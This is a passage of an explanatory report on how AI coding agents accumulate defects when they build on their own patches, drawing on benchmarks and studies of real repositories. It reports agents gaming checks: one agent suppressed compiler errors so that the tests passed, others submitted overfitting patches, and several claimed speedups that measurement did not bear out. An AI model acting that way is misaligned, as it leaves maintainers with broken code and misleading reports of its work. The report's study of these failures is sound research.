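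*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) applies a related idea to many simultaneous changes. In its model, faults begin to spread when the product of two quantities reaches 1. One of these quantities grows with the amount of concurrent work on shared files. Past this threshold, a fault can spread even if reviewers keep up with the workload. A sudden rise in failures at some level of activity would not confirm the model, because overloaded reviewers could produce the same pattern.

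### Human maintenance has the same problem

People also introduce bugs while fixing bugs. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system, and found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of operations that run at the same time, the share was 39%.

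These rates look similar to the 10% to 20% for agents on Python projects, but Yin and colleagues counted wrong fixes that had already caused trouble, while people auditing agents' fixes searched for faults that nobody had reported. Bugs in operating systems are also probably harder to fix than many of those in SWE-bench. The comparison therefore can't show whether people or agents make more mistakes. Still, it is evidence that large systems can remain in use despite a substantial share of wrong fixes, provided that people keep finding and correcting them.

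Familiarity with the code seems to help developers write correct fixes. Developers who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. A coding agent usually starts a task with no experience of the project, though it can read the relevant files much faster than a person can.

#### Chains of regressions in Linux

Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, also give some evidence about how often one repair leads to another. They traced 1,579 regression bugs to the changes that had caused or fixed them. In one case, a change to the graphics code led to crashes on some Intel chips. The fix for the crashes failed to detect the size of a memory table on another chip, and the fix for that problem introduced a third bug. One of the developers wanted to avoid a series of fixes that each repaired the one before. The final repair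 came 290 days after the first report.

Such chains were uncommon and mostly short. Of 1,542 fixing changes, 60 (3.9%) introduced another regression bug in the data set. The researchers identified 100 chains, some of them overlapping, and 95 contained only two bugs. This suggests that *g* in the model is far below 1. The true value is higher, because the study includes only regressions that someone reported and could trace to a change. But even if one in four repairs introduced a defect, the ceiling in the example would rise by only a third.

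The chains were still expensive. In one Linux version, bugs on chains took about 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated regressions.

#### Lehman's laws

Meir Lehman described this long-term trend in his "laws" of software evolution, which he began to develop in the 1970s from data on IBM's OS/360 operating system. The law of continuing change holds that a program in real use must keep adapting or it becomes less and less satisfactory. The law of increasing complexity holds that a changing program grows more complex unless someone works to prevent it. Lehman later added a law of declining quality, which holds that a program's quality declines unless people rigorously maintain it.

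These laws are generalizations from observed projects, and later research has supported continuing change more consistently than declining quality. They suggest that two assumptions of the stock model are too simple. First, patches keep arriving as long as a program is in use. Second, if complexity makes mistakes more likely and harder to find, *q* rises and *h* falls as the code ages. Lehman's exceptions matter as much as the laws, because a team can counteract both changes by spending some of its effort on simplifying the code.

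### How far the assumptions matter

#### Correlated errors

The 12% chance that 20 patches are all correct depends on errors being independent. Suppose instead that an agent gets 20% of its patches wrong on the difficult half of projects and none wrong on the other half. The average error rate is still 10%, but the chance of 20 correct patches on a random project is now about 51%. In the stock model, the average number of latent defects doesn't change, but the difficult projects head towards 200 each and the others stay at zero.

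Errors within one project can also share a cause, such as a misunderstanding about how the program stores dates. A developer who finds one may then find the rest. But tests based on the same misunderstanding will miss them all.

#### Changing error rates

The wrong-acceptance share may rise as the code deteriorates, and experiments with chains of tasks have found that agents' results decline. Better models lower the share. If *q* falls from 10% to 2%, the ceiling in the example falls from 100 to 20. But the old defects disappear slowly, and a project that had reached 100 would still have about 49 after 20 cycles with the better model. If the better model also leads the team to accept 250 patches per cycle instead of 50, the inflow is again 5 defects per cycle and the ceiling returns to 100.

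#### Harmless defects

*A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes that a program has many faults that rarely cause a failure and only a few that often do. This assumption fits engineers' experience and a NASA study. Users quickly find the faults that often cause failures, so the latent faults that remain are increasingly ones that seldom cause trouble.

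When some defects are harder to find than others, more of them accumulate than the average chance of removal suggests. Suppose half of the new defects have a 9% chance of removal per cycle and the other half have a 1% chance. The average is still 5%, but the total levels off at about 278 defects instead of 100, and 250 of those are the hard-to-find kind. The harm probably grows much less than the number of defects. Security flaws are an exception, because an attacker can search for and exploit a fault that ordinary users never trigger.

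Some defects also disappear unnoticed when developers delete or rewrite the code. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) notes that this happens to many mistakes in the kernel. In the example, if rewriting removed another 5% of defects per cycle, the ceiling would fall to about 50. Rewriting can also introduce defects, so this helps only if the new code has fewer than the old.

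#### Agents that repair earlier mistakes

Agents might also raise *h* by searching for old defects instead of waiting for bug reports. If this increased the chance of removal from 5% to 20% per cycle, the ceiling in the example would fall to 25. The FixedBench results call for caution because agents usually left a wrong patch in place even when they had the issue it was supposed to resolve. But those agents were answering an ordinary request rather than auditing earlier patches. An agent asked to do such an audit might find more of the mistakes, although its repairs would need the same checks as any other patch.

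## What happens in experiments when agents build on their own patches?

Agents that build on their own earlier changes finish much less of the work correctly than agents that start each task from the developers' code. One reason is that even a small error rate adds up over many changes. Another is that agents seldom notice or repair their mistakes, and they tend to fail more often on requests that come after a mistake. Agent code that is correct so far seems to be nearly as good a base for further changes as human code.

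SWE-bench and similar benchmarks reset the code before every task, so they can't measure what happens when agents build on their own patches. Four experiments from 2026 keep the agent's changes in place. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues) had agents update an old version of a Python project to a later one. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues), first called EvoClaw, replayed parts of the history of seven projects. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them. The most recent, from November 2026, is Cuadron and Gupta's *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, whose benchmark is called BOBA-Bench.

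| Benchmark | Starting code | Amount of work | Tests for the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CI | 68 Python projects | 100 tasks of up to 20 rounds | Visible |
| SWE-Milestone | 7 projects in five languages | 98 milestones | Hidden |
| SlopCodeBench | None | 36 problems with 196 checkpoints | Hidden |
| BOBA-Bench | 140 Python projects, mostly small | 280 chains of 20 requests | Hidden |

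### Defects that only the experimenters can see

In the three benchmarks with hidden tests, the agent decides when a request is finished. If the hidden tests then fail, the agent has accepted a wrong patch, and the next request builds on it. The experimenters can count these defects because they have tests that a team relying on the agent would usually lack. In SWE-CI, by contrast, one of the agents sees the failing tests after each round, so a new defect stays hidden only until the next round.

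The counts leave out faults that the experimenters' tests also miss. One SWE-Milestone task required the command shell Nushell to reject `break` and `continue` statements outside a loop, using a check at a particular stage of compilation. The agent removed the checks at that stage and suppressed the error for every block of code. The tests still passed, but only because another part of the program happened to catch the misplaced statements.

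Hidden tests can also reject good work. For BOBA-Bench, language models reviewed all 4,787 failed requests from the agents' first attempts. They attributed 795 of the failures (17%) to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it, but no person checked these judgments.

### Regressions with the failing tests in view

The start and end points of a SWE-CI task are on average 71 commits and 233 days apart, and the goal is to pass all the tests of the later version. Chen and colleagues divided the work between two agents, which normally used the same model. A planning agent reads the failing tests, looks for the causes and writes one to five requirements. A coding agent then changes the code to meet them. A separate system runs the tests, and the next round starts with the new list of failures.

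Of 20 models from eight companies, most avoided all regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Even a 7% chance of breaking something in each round would leave only about 23% of 20-round tasks free of regressions. Weaker models also had more chances to break something, because they tended to use all 20 rounds while stronger ones finished early.

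The rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the coding agent is forbidden to run tests and so can't catch a regression before handing over its work. But the planning agent learns about broken tests in the next round and can ask for a repair. Most models still failed to meet all the requirements by the end in more than half of the tasks.

SWE-CI provides little evidence that agents cause regressions more often as the work goes on. In later rounds, regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models, and each regression affected fewer tests for 11 of the 20.

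### New features arrive while old ones break

A SWE-Milestone task, or milestone, is a group of related commits that together add a feature or make some other substantial change. The agent receives a specification averaging about 1,350 words, and the developers' version of a milestone averages 570 lines. After submitting a milestone, the agent can't revise it, and the milestones that depend on it become available. The agent works in one long session, so it has at least a summary of what it did before.

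Deng and colleagues grade each milestone on two measures:

*recall* = new tests fixed / new tests required

*precision* = (new tests fixed + 1) / (new tests fixed + existing tests broken + 1)

Recall measures how much of the new feature works, and precision falls when the agent breaks existing behaviour. Suppose a milestone has 10 new tests, and the agent makes 8 of them pass but breaks 15 existing tests. Recall is 80% and precision is 9/24, or 37.5%. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low whenever either is low. In this example it is about 51%.

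Precision can be low even when most of the program still works. An average milestone has 17 new tests and about 6,200 regression tests, so 15 broken regression tests would be only about 0.2% of them.

When each milestone started from the developers' code, leading models scored over 80%. When the milestones came in sequence, the highest score was 38%, for Claude Opus 4.6. No model got more than 13.4% of the milestones completely right. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

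Both conditions used the same milestones, so the difficulty of the milestones can't explain the drop. But scores on separate milestones were high partly because reviewers had revised the specifications until strong models could do most of the work when they started from the developers' code.

Deng and colleagues also tracked cumulative recall and precision over a run. For the stronger models, recall rose in nearly a straight line, so late milestones added about as much working new behaviour as early ones. Precision levelled off for every model they tested. They conclude that agents can still write new features late in a run but can't keep regressions from accumulating.

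The way the two measures work probably contributes to this difference. Each milestone comes with new tests, and an agent can pass many of them even if older parts of the program are broken. An existing test that starts failing can keep failing, and it then appears to lower precision at every later milestone, so a single unrepaired fault may count many times. The agent also gets a detailed description of the new feature, but no comparable list of the older behaviour it must preserve.

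### Error chains

Deng and colleagues built error chains to follow individual faults. A chain starts when a test that used to pass begins to fail. They then record what happens to that test at every later milestone, until it passes again or the run ends. At each milestone, the test may fail because of a fault inherited from an earlier milestone that the new one depends on, or a change elsewhere may affect it. It may also not run at all, for instance if faulty code prevents it from starting.

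In the runs of Claude Opus 4.6, inherited failures and tests that didn't run made up a growing share of the events as the work progressed. A language model compared the agent's code with the developers' version to identify how each chain started. Chains that began with faulty logic accounted for about 57% of the events, and the other chains began with a missing part or an unnecessary change.

One misplaced check can start a chain. In Dubbo, a Java framework, the task was to skip one processing step for a certain type of parameter. The developers put the check in the method that processes a parameter, but the agent put it in the method that decides whether to accept one. As a result, the component rejected these parameters and three existing tests failed.

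Cuadron and Gupta also tracked failing tests in BOBA-Bench. Depending on the model, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain of requests ever passed again, and most of those repairs came within one or two requests of the failure. Older defects were much less likely to be removed than new ones in these runs, whereas in the previous section's stock model a defect has the same chance of removal in every cycle. The experiment had no users reporting bugs, though, and such reports would probably have led to more repairs.

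Most of what the agents broke was their own earlier work. Cuadron and Gupta examined 1,251 regressions in which an existing test stopped passing, and in 1,111 of them the test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain. In one chain, GPT-5.6 added some decorators (functions that modify other functions) for request 8. It later had to change them so that users could combine them, but it no longer had access to the earlier conversation. It searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve, found that the decorators had first appeared in the latest commit, and concluded that it was free to redesign them. The redesign broke two of request 8's tests.

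### Twenty requests in a row

Each BOBA-Bench request covers a short stretch of a project's history. A language model wrote its description from the tests the developers had added, and models from three companies checked whether the description contained enough information to pass those tests. The agent starts every request in a new conversation, with only the description and the current code. A separate program then runs the hidden tests for all the requests so far. The agent never learns the results, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass.

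Ten models attempted each of the 280 chains eight times. The table shows six of them and the average of all ten.

| Model | All tests pass after request 20 | No miss or breakage at any point | All tests pass in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 63.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 77.5% |
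| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 60.0% |
| Average of ten models | 51% | 40% | 71% |

The second column is lower than the first because agents sometimes repaired their mistakes by the end of a chain.

Cuadron and Gupta contrast the average of 51% with the roughly 95% of single requests that agents complete when they start from the developers' code. The low completion rates are not evidence that mistakes make later requests harder, because they would be about as low if mistakes had no effect. If each request had a 95% chance of success regardless of earlier mistakes, an agent would get through 20 requests without a mistake only 36% of the time, compared with the measured average of 40%.

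A constant error rate fits the results closely. In chains still free of mistakes, agents made their first mistake on about 3% to 6% of requests, depending on the model. Applying that rate to 20 requests in a row predicts each model's share of mistake-free chains to within 3 percentage points. Across all requests, including those after a chain's first mistake, 8.6% introduced a new failure. The share is about 7% without the 795 failures that a model attributed to the tests.

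Some chains were much harder than others. On the first attempt, 44 chains were completed by none of the ten models and 46 by all ten. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would have fallen into each group.

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but the results did little to predict which submissions were wrong. Of the submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Many of the wrong submissions were therefore overfitting patches, as in the earlier experiments with self-written tests.

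### Is an agent's code a worse base than a developer's?

Code that agents write might be harder to build on even when it works. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of a project, one where the developers had written the earlier changes and one where the agent had written them itself. The agent could retry each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests, so both versions were correct by that measure.

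Across 11 models, the success rate on the next request averaged about one percentage point lower on the agent's code. The largest difference was 3.6 points, and for eight models the difference could easily have been due to chance. Comparisons after 4, 9 and 14 requests showed no clear decline as the agent's share of the code grew, though the estimates after 14 requests are imprecise.

An unrepaired mistake made a larger difference. The next request failed in 22% to 30% of cases, depending on the model, even though the researchers counted only that request's own tests. The requests that follow a mistake may simply be harder than others, so they also had three models try the same requests on the developers' code:

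| Model | Fails on the agent's code after a mistake | Fails on the developers' code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

Mistakes appear to make later requests harder for two of the three models. The evidence is weaker for Claude Fable 5 because its interval includes zero.

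The reason for this difference is less clear. It was about as large when the next request did not involve the code from the failed one, although those estimates are very uncertain. If agents failed only because they were extending faulty code, the difference should have been smaller in these cases. One possible explanation is that a missing function can stop a whole test file from loading, so tests for the new request fail along with the old ones.

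### Verification or ability?

Cuadron and Gupta conclude that agents working alone are limited by the mistakes they can't see rather than by the code they write. A further experiment supports this. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair its work. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than on code that had been correct all along. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message didn't help, so the gain came from the message.

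When the researchers also rejected one in ten correct submissions at random, completion fell by at most 2 points, but rejecting every second correct submission cancelled most of the gain. AI reviewers could not supply the message, because none of the ten models judged finished requests much better than chance.

But the results also suggest that ability matters a lot. An agent that makes a mistake in 5% of requests completes 36% of chains without a mistake. If it made mistakes in only 1% of requests, it would complete 82%, even if it checked its work no better.

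Agents also often failed to fix mistakes they knew about. With the message, they repaired 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests, depending on the model, compared with 8% to 30% without it. Between 26% and 55% of the chains still ended with a failing test or no final result. The repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points. Two models that got the same bare rejection after every failed repair still had more than 40% of their misses left after eight rounds. Telling them once which tests had failed helped about as much as three bare rejections.

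The comparison between agent code and human code includes only points that an agent reached after completing every earlier request correctly, which probably favours easier projects. Half of the projects had no more than 424 lines of code when their first chain began, and a design that is awkward to extend may cause little trouble in a program that small. Fourteen requests may also be too few for the problems to appear.

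The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the one Cuadron and Gupta make. Across a dozen or so requests on small projects, correct code from an agent is almost as easy to extend as a developer's. Agents would finish more chains if an external check caught their mistakes, but they would also need to make fewer mistakes and get better at fixing them.

### Code that works but gets messier

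The results so far concern how programs behave. SlopCodeBench also measures how their code is organized, and code can become messier even when the program still behaves correctly.

Each SlopCodeBench problem has three to eight checkpoints, and the agent extends the existing program at each one. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for given text. Later checkpoints add support for other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections. The specifications define only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent chooses the design and must build on it at later checkpoints. As in BOBA-Bench, the agent has no access to its earlier conversations.

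The best agent, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no agent solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish. Each checkpoint repeats all the tests from earlier ones, so an early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only the tests for the new requirements, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of the checkpoints. When they counted only the tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows explicitly, it passed 66.8%. Inherited mistakes therefore explain only some of the failures, and many checkpoints failed because of new special cases and error conditions.

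#### How the researchers measured structure

The first structural measure, erosion, is high when a few complicated functions contain most of a program's complexity. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every `if` or loop. Each function has a weight:

*weight* = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and ten 16-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function weighs 200 and the small ones together weigh 160, so erosion is 200/360, or about 0.56.

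The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the `main` function, which grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The function ended up with separate, nearly identical code for each of seven command-line options.

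#### Comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each one's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

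The difference in the averages is large, and it holds for small hobby projects as well as famous ones. The growth rates are harder to compare because a step for an agent is a whole new set of requirements, while a step for a human project is the interval between two sampled commits. The agents were also writing new programs, whereas many of the human projects were mature. The verbosity measure may be biased against agents because its patterns came partly from habits that people had noticed in agents' code.

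The coding-style results from SWE-CI are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues found that, on tasks the models solved, code from all 20 models scored worse than the developers' code on the Maintainability Index, which combines several measures of size and complexity. Code from 15 of the models did better than the developers' on surface rules such as line length and naming.

#### Better prompts

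Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts meant to improve the code. One was a list of habits to avoid, such as deep nesting and functions that do too much, and the other was an instruction to plan before writing. Both made the code cleaner from the start, but in most cases it still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

The list of habits cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which the model passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. That drop is 11 of 196 checkpoints, so it may be partly chance. For GPT 5.3 Codex, the list cut average erosion from 0.64 to 0.42, and the pass rate stayed at 11.2%. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12%.

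#### Does messy code lead to wrong behaviour?

SlopCodeBench found almost no correlation (−0.02) between the erosion of an agent's code and the agent's pass rate at the next checkpoint. Erosion correlated weakly with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.17), so agents may need slightly more work to extend messy code. Program size predicted both the pass rate and the cost better than erosion did.

This agrees with the small difference that Cuadron and Gupta found between correct agent code and human code. But a SlopCodeBench problem has at most eight checkpoints, while real projects can go through years of changes. Messy code is also harder to read, and neither experiment measured how that affects the people who review or repair it.

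### Gains of newer models

SWE-CI tested models released up to early 2026, and each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones. The gains were less consistent on the other three benchmarks. The table compares earlier and later models from the same company.

| Benchmark and measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone, score | Claude Opus 4.5: 25.9% | Claude Opus 4.6: 36.3% |
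| SWE-Milestone, score | GPT 5.2-Codex: 13.5% | GPT 5.3-Codex: 28.9% |
| SWE-Milestone, score | Gemini 3 Pro: 24.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 23.3% |
| SlopCodeBench, checkpoints passed | Claude Opus 4.5: 9.2% | Claude Opus 4.7: 8.2% |
| SlopCodeBench, checkpoints passed | GPT 5.2 Codex: 9.7% | GPT 5.5: 14.8% |
| BOBA-Bench, chains completed | Claude Opus 4.8: 39.2% | Claude Opus 5.5: 66.7% |
| BOBA-Bench, chains completed | GPT-5.6 Sol: 45.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 53.2% |

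Code structure improved only for some models. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7.

BOBA-Bench has the newest models. The rate of first mistakes there fell from about 6% per request with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, to about 3% with Claude Opus 5.5, released that September. This doubled the share of chains without any mistake. The models that did best on SWE-Milestone and SlopCodeBench are older than any in BOBA-Bench, so their scores probably understate what current agents can do. But even at 3% per request, an agent would get through 50 requests without a mistake only about 22% of the time.

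## What has been observed in real codebases that agents change?

Two studies of open-source projects found that agents' merged changes need corrections more often than people's do. But agents' code seems to last about as long as human code before someone changes it. A few companies have let agents write whole programs with little or no human review. These companies report that the software works, but they don't say how many defects it had.

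All of this evidence is observational. People in real projects decide which tasks to give to an agent, so agents' changes may need more fixes partly because the tasks were different.

### Performance fixes that maintainers merged

A performance fix should make a program faster or less wasteful without changing its results. Ordinary tests can't show whether it worked, because the slow version passes them too. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore measured some performance fixes themselves. They started from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub, and identified 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in 582 repositories. By October 2025, the projects had merged 625 of these fixes and rejected 480.

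The researchers rebuilt 30 of the merged fixes and ran the old and new versions 12 times each at three workload sizes. They counted a fix as successful if it improved performance on the largest workload by at least 5%, the difference was statistically significant, and the gain was consistent with any figure the agent had claimed. Eighteen fixes succeeded and three fell short of the claimed gain. Of the other nine, six brought no significant gain and three made the program slower.

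They also generated tests for the changed lines and ran them on both versions. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the new version behaved differently in a way the pull request didn't mention. In 10 of these, it failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. For example, one fix to a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client through when more than 1,024 clients were active. Another, in the Java library java-util, replaced a search through every key with a binary search. This was 4.8 times faster with 600 keys, but it missed a key that someone had inserted in descending order. The project later fixed that bug.

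The agents' own tests would not have caught these faults, and most could not show that the fixes worked. The tests ran on the old code in 28 cases and passed in 17 of them. Regression tests normally pass on the old code, but tests that do so can't show that a fix made the code faster. Only two fixes came with tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason. In a fix for the build tool Rsbuild, Copilot added a speed test with a 100-millisecond limit, although the old code took only about 0.04 milliseconds.

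Some merged fixes received almost no scrutiny. Codex changed the audio library wavesurfer.js to store frequency data so that zooming would not recalculate it. The owner merged the change four minutes later without a comment. The new code checks a stored value that it never sets, so it still recalculates the data every time.

The researchers chose 30 fixes that changed a test and were easy to build and measure, rather than a random sample. This favours small changes whose gains can easily disappear, so the share that failed to deliver a gain may be lower among all merged fixes. The researchers didn't re-run human fixes in the same way, so the results don't show that people do better.

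### How often merged changes need a fix

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compares 6,774 agent pull requests with 5,044 human ones from popular projects, nearly all merged in the first seven months of 2025. The researchers counted a later pull request as a possible fix if it merged within 30 days, was labelled as a fix and edited one of the same files. A language model then judged whether it corrected the specific earlier change. One of the researchers checked 60 of the fixes the model had confirmed and found that the model was right about 54.

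The table covers the period for which the researchers had data on both groups.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a confirmed fix | 74 (3.7%) | 95 (2.3%) |

Within the same repositories, agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of a confirmed fix (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference was present from the first day, and half of the fixes came within a week.

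The agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' work, and people opened 27.4%. A person may have noticed the fault and asked the agent to repair it, so these percentages don't measure how often agents found their own mistakes.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code for up to 13 months in 182 repositories. Later commits changed or removed agent-written lines at about the same overall rate as human-written lines, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes and reverts, was 46% higher for agent-written lines. Projects needed more corrective work, including work by people, in months after agents had contributed a larger share of the code.

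The maintenance burden of agents' code was also higher in projects that merged more changes without review, by about 6% on average for every additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. Review may have prevented some of this work, but projects that skip review may differ in other ways too. Humans made most of the commits in these projects, which averaged about 1,860 human commits and 170 agent commits each, so the findings are weak evidence about projects that agents maintain alone.

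### How long faults remain

The largest of these studies, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), examined 302,600 commits by five AI coding tools in 6,299 repositories. It used static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns without running the program, to check the code before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Of the 484,366 issues, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it wrong. Another 6.0% were possible errors in behaviour, and 4.7% were possible security problems.

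The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added more errors and security problems than they removed. Of the issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was similar for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) and those less than three months old (21.3%). One explanation is that developers remove most issues quickly and then leave the rest alone, as the agents in BOBA-Bench did with failing tests. But the older and newer issues come from different projects and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

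Liu and colleagues also didn't construct a human baseline for these figures, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace in a commit. Static analysis can't detect most overfitting patches, since a patch like CodeStory's for `Point2D` contains no suspicious pattern.

Three of their examples show how long a serious fault can last:

- In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting data from websites, Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, so the program crashed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days.
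- In librealsense, a library for Intel's depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant but never defined the constant. The script stayed broken for more than three weeks.
- In Microsoft's Data Formulator, Copilot inserted a table name from the user directly into a database query, which could let an attacker run their own commands. This code stayed in the project for several weeks.

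Simply running the affected lines would have exposed the first two faults. The third would pass any test that used an ordinary table name. Liu and colleagues link each fault to a specific AI-written commit, but they don't report whether the faults harmed any users.

### Why studies of survival disagree

Several studies use code survival as a sign of quality, but their results differ. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that Popescu and colleagues found human commits survived in full more often than agent commits, though the differences were small. Kraishan found that no agent's code needed more follow-up commits than human code, although projects reverted Devin's pull requests more often.

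*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much findings about code survival depend on the method, by analysing the same 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to survive longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. Of 22 analyses that compared code across repositories, 15 found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 found this after accounting for how often lines in the same repository change together. Comparisons within the same repository found no difference.

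Seemingly minor choices in the analysis had large effects. Developers often copy third-party code into a project and later replace all of it at once. Including this code raised the modification rate for people's lines from 30.1% to 50.3%. The rate for agents' lines stayed at about 23%, because very little of their code was copied from third parties. In an earlier analysis of the same data, a search for the keyword "auth" misclassified many commits because it also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits.

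How commits are classified also matters for Xia and Miller's main finding. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data and also found no significant difference in overall survival, but whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on how they classified the commits. The evidence for a higher correction rate is therefore weaker than the 46% figure suggests, though the separate result from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues is also consistent with a higher rate.

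Code survival is also an imperfect measure of correctness. A wrong line may last because nobody uses it, and developers often change correct code to add a feature.

#### Who wrote the code?

All of these studies identify agents' work from traces such as bot accounts, email addresses, branch names and "Co-authored-by" lines. Rahman and Shihab checked 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had written the important changes in 67.1%, a person had written them in 6.2%, and both had contributed in 21.8%. The rest were unclear. The human group probably also contains some AI-written code, since developers don't always disclose it.

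People also do work that is hard to see in the final code. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of Claude Code in which nearly half of the merged pull requests needed human revision before merging. Whether such code survives depends on the reviewer's work as well as the agent's.

### Teams that let agents write everything

In three accounts from 2026, people describe projects they ran in which agents wrote all or nearly all of the code. Two of these people work for companies that sell coding agents.

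#### OpenAI's internal product

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account, describes a product that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote from an empty repository. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code from roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used it. The team grew from three engineers to seven, and none of them wrote code by hand. The codebase grew by more than 6,000 lines a day on average, too many for a team that size to read closely.

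People could review changes but didn't have to. Codex reviewed its own work, asked other agents for reviews and revised the code until those agents were satisfied. It could also start a separate copy of the program for each change, operate it through a browser and read its logs. Automatic checks enforced rules about how parts of the program could depend on each other. The engineers decided what to build, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the results.

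The main problem Lopopolo reports is a gradual decline in code quality. Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including bad ones, and the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The team later wrote down its principles and had Codex look for violations on a regular schedule. Most of the resulting changes took a person less than a minute to review.

This clean-up may slow the growth in messiness that SlopCodeBench measured, but it won't necessarily find wrong behaviour in tidy code. The team also merged changes with few mandatory checks because it expected later corrections to take little effort. That is riskier when a wrong patch can lose data or expose a password. Lopopolo doesn't yet know how well the design will work over several years.

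#### Anthropic's compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

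The agents had unusually good tests. Carlini collected existing test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new checks to catch them. He could also use GCC, an established compiler, as a test oracle, whereas most software has no trusted equivalent to compare with. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the fault lay in the files that the new compiler had compiled.

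Even so, near the end of the project the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini added stricter automatic checks to stop this. He later tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, such as its reliance on GCC for an early stage of booting Linux on x86 processors, where it couldn't produce small enough code. New features and bug fixes still frequently broke things that had worked. Carlini warns that it is easy to see passing tests and assume the job is done, "when this is rarely the case".

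#### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

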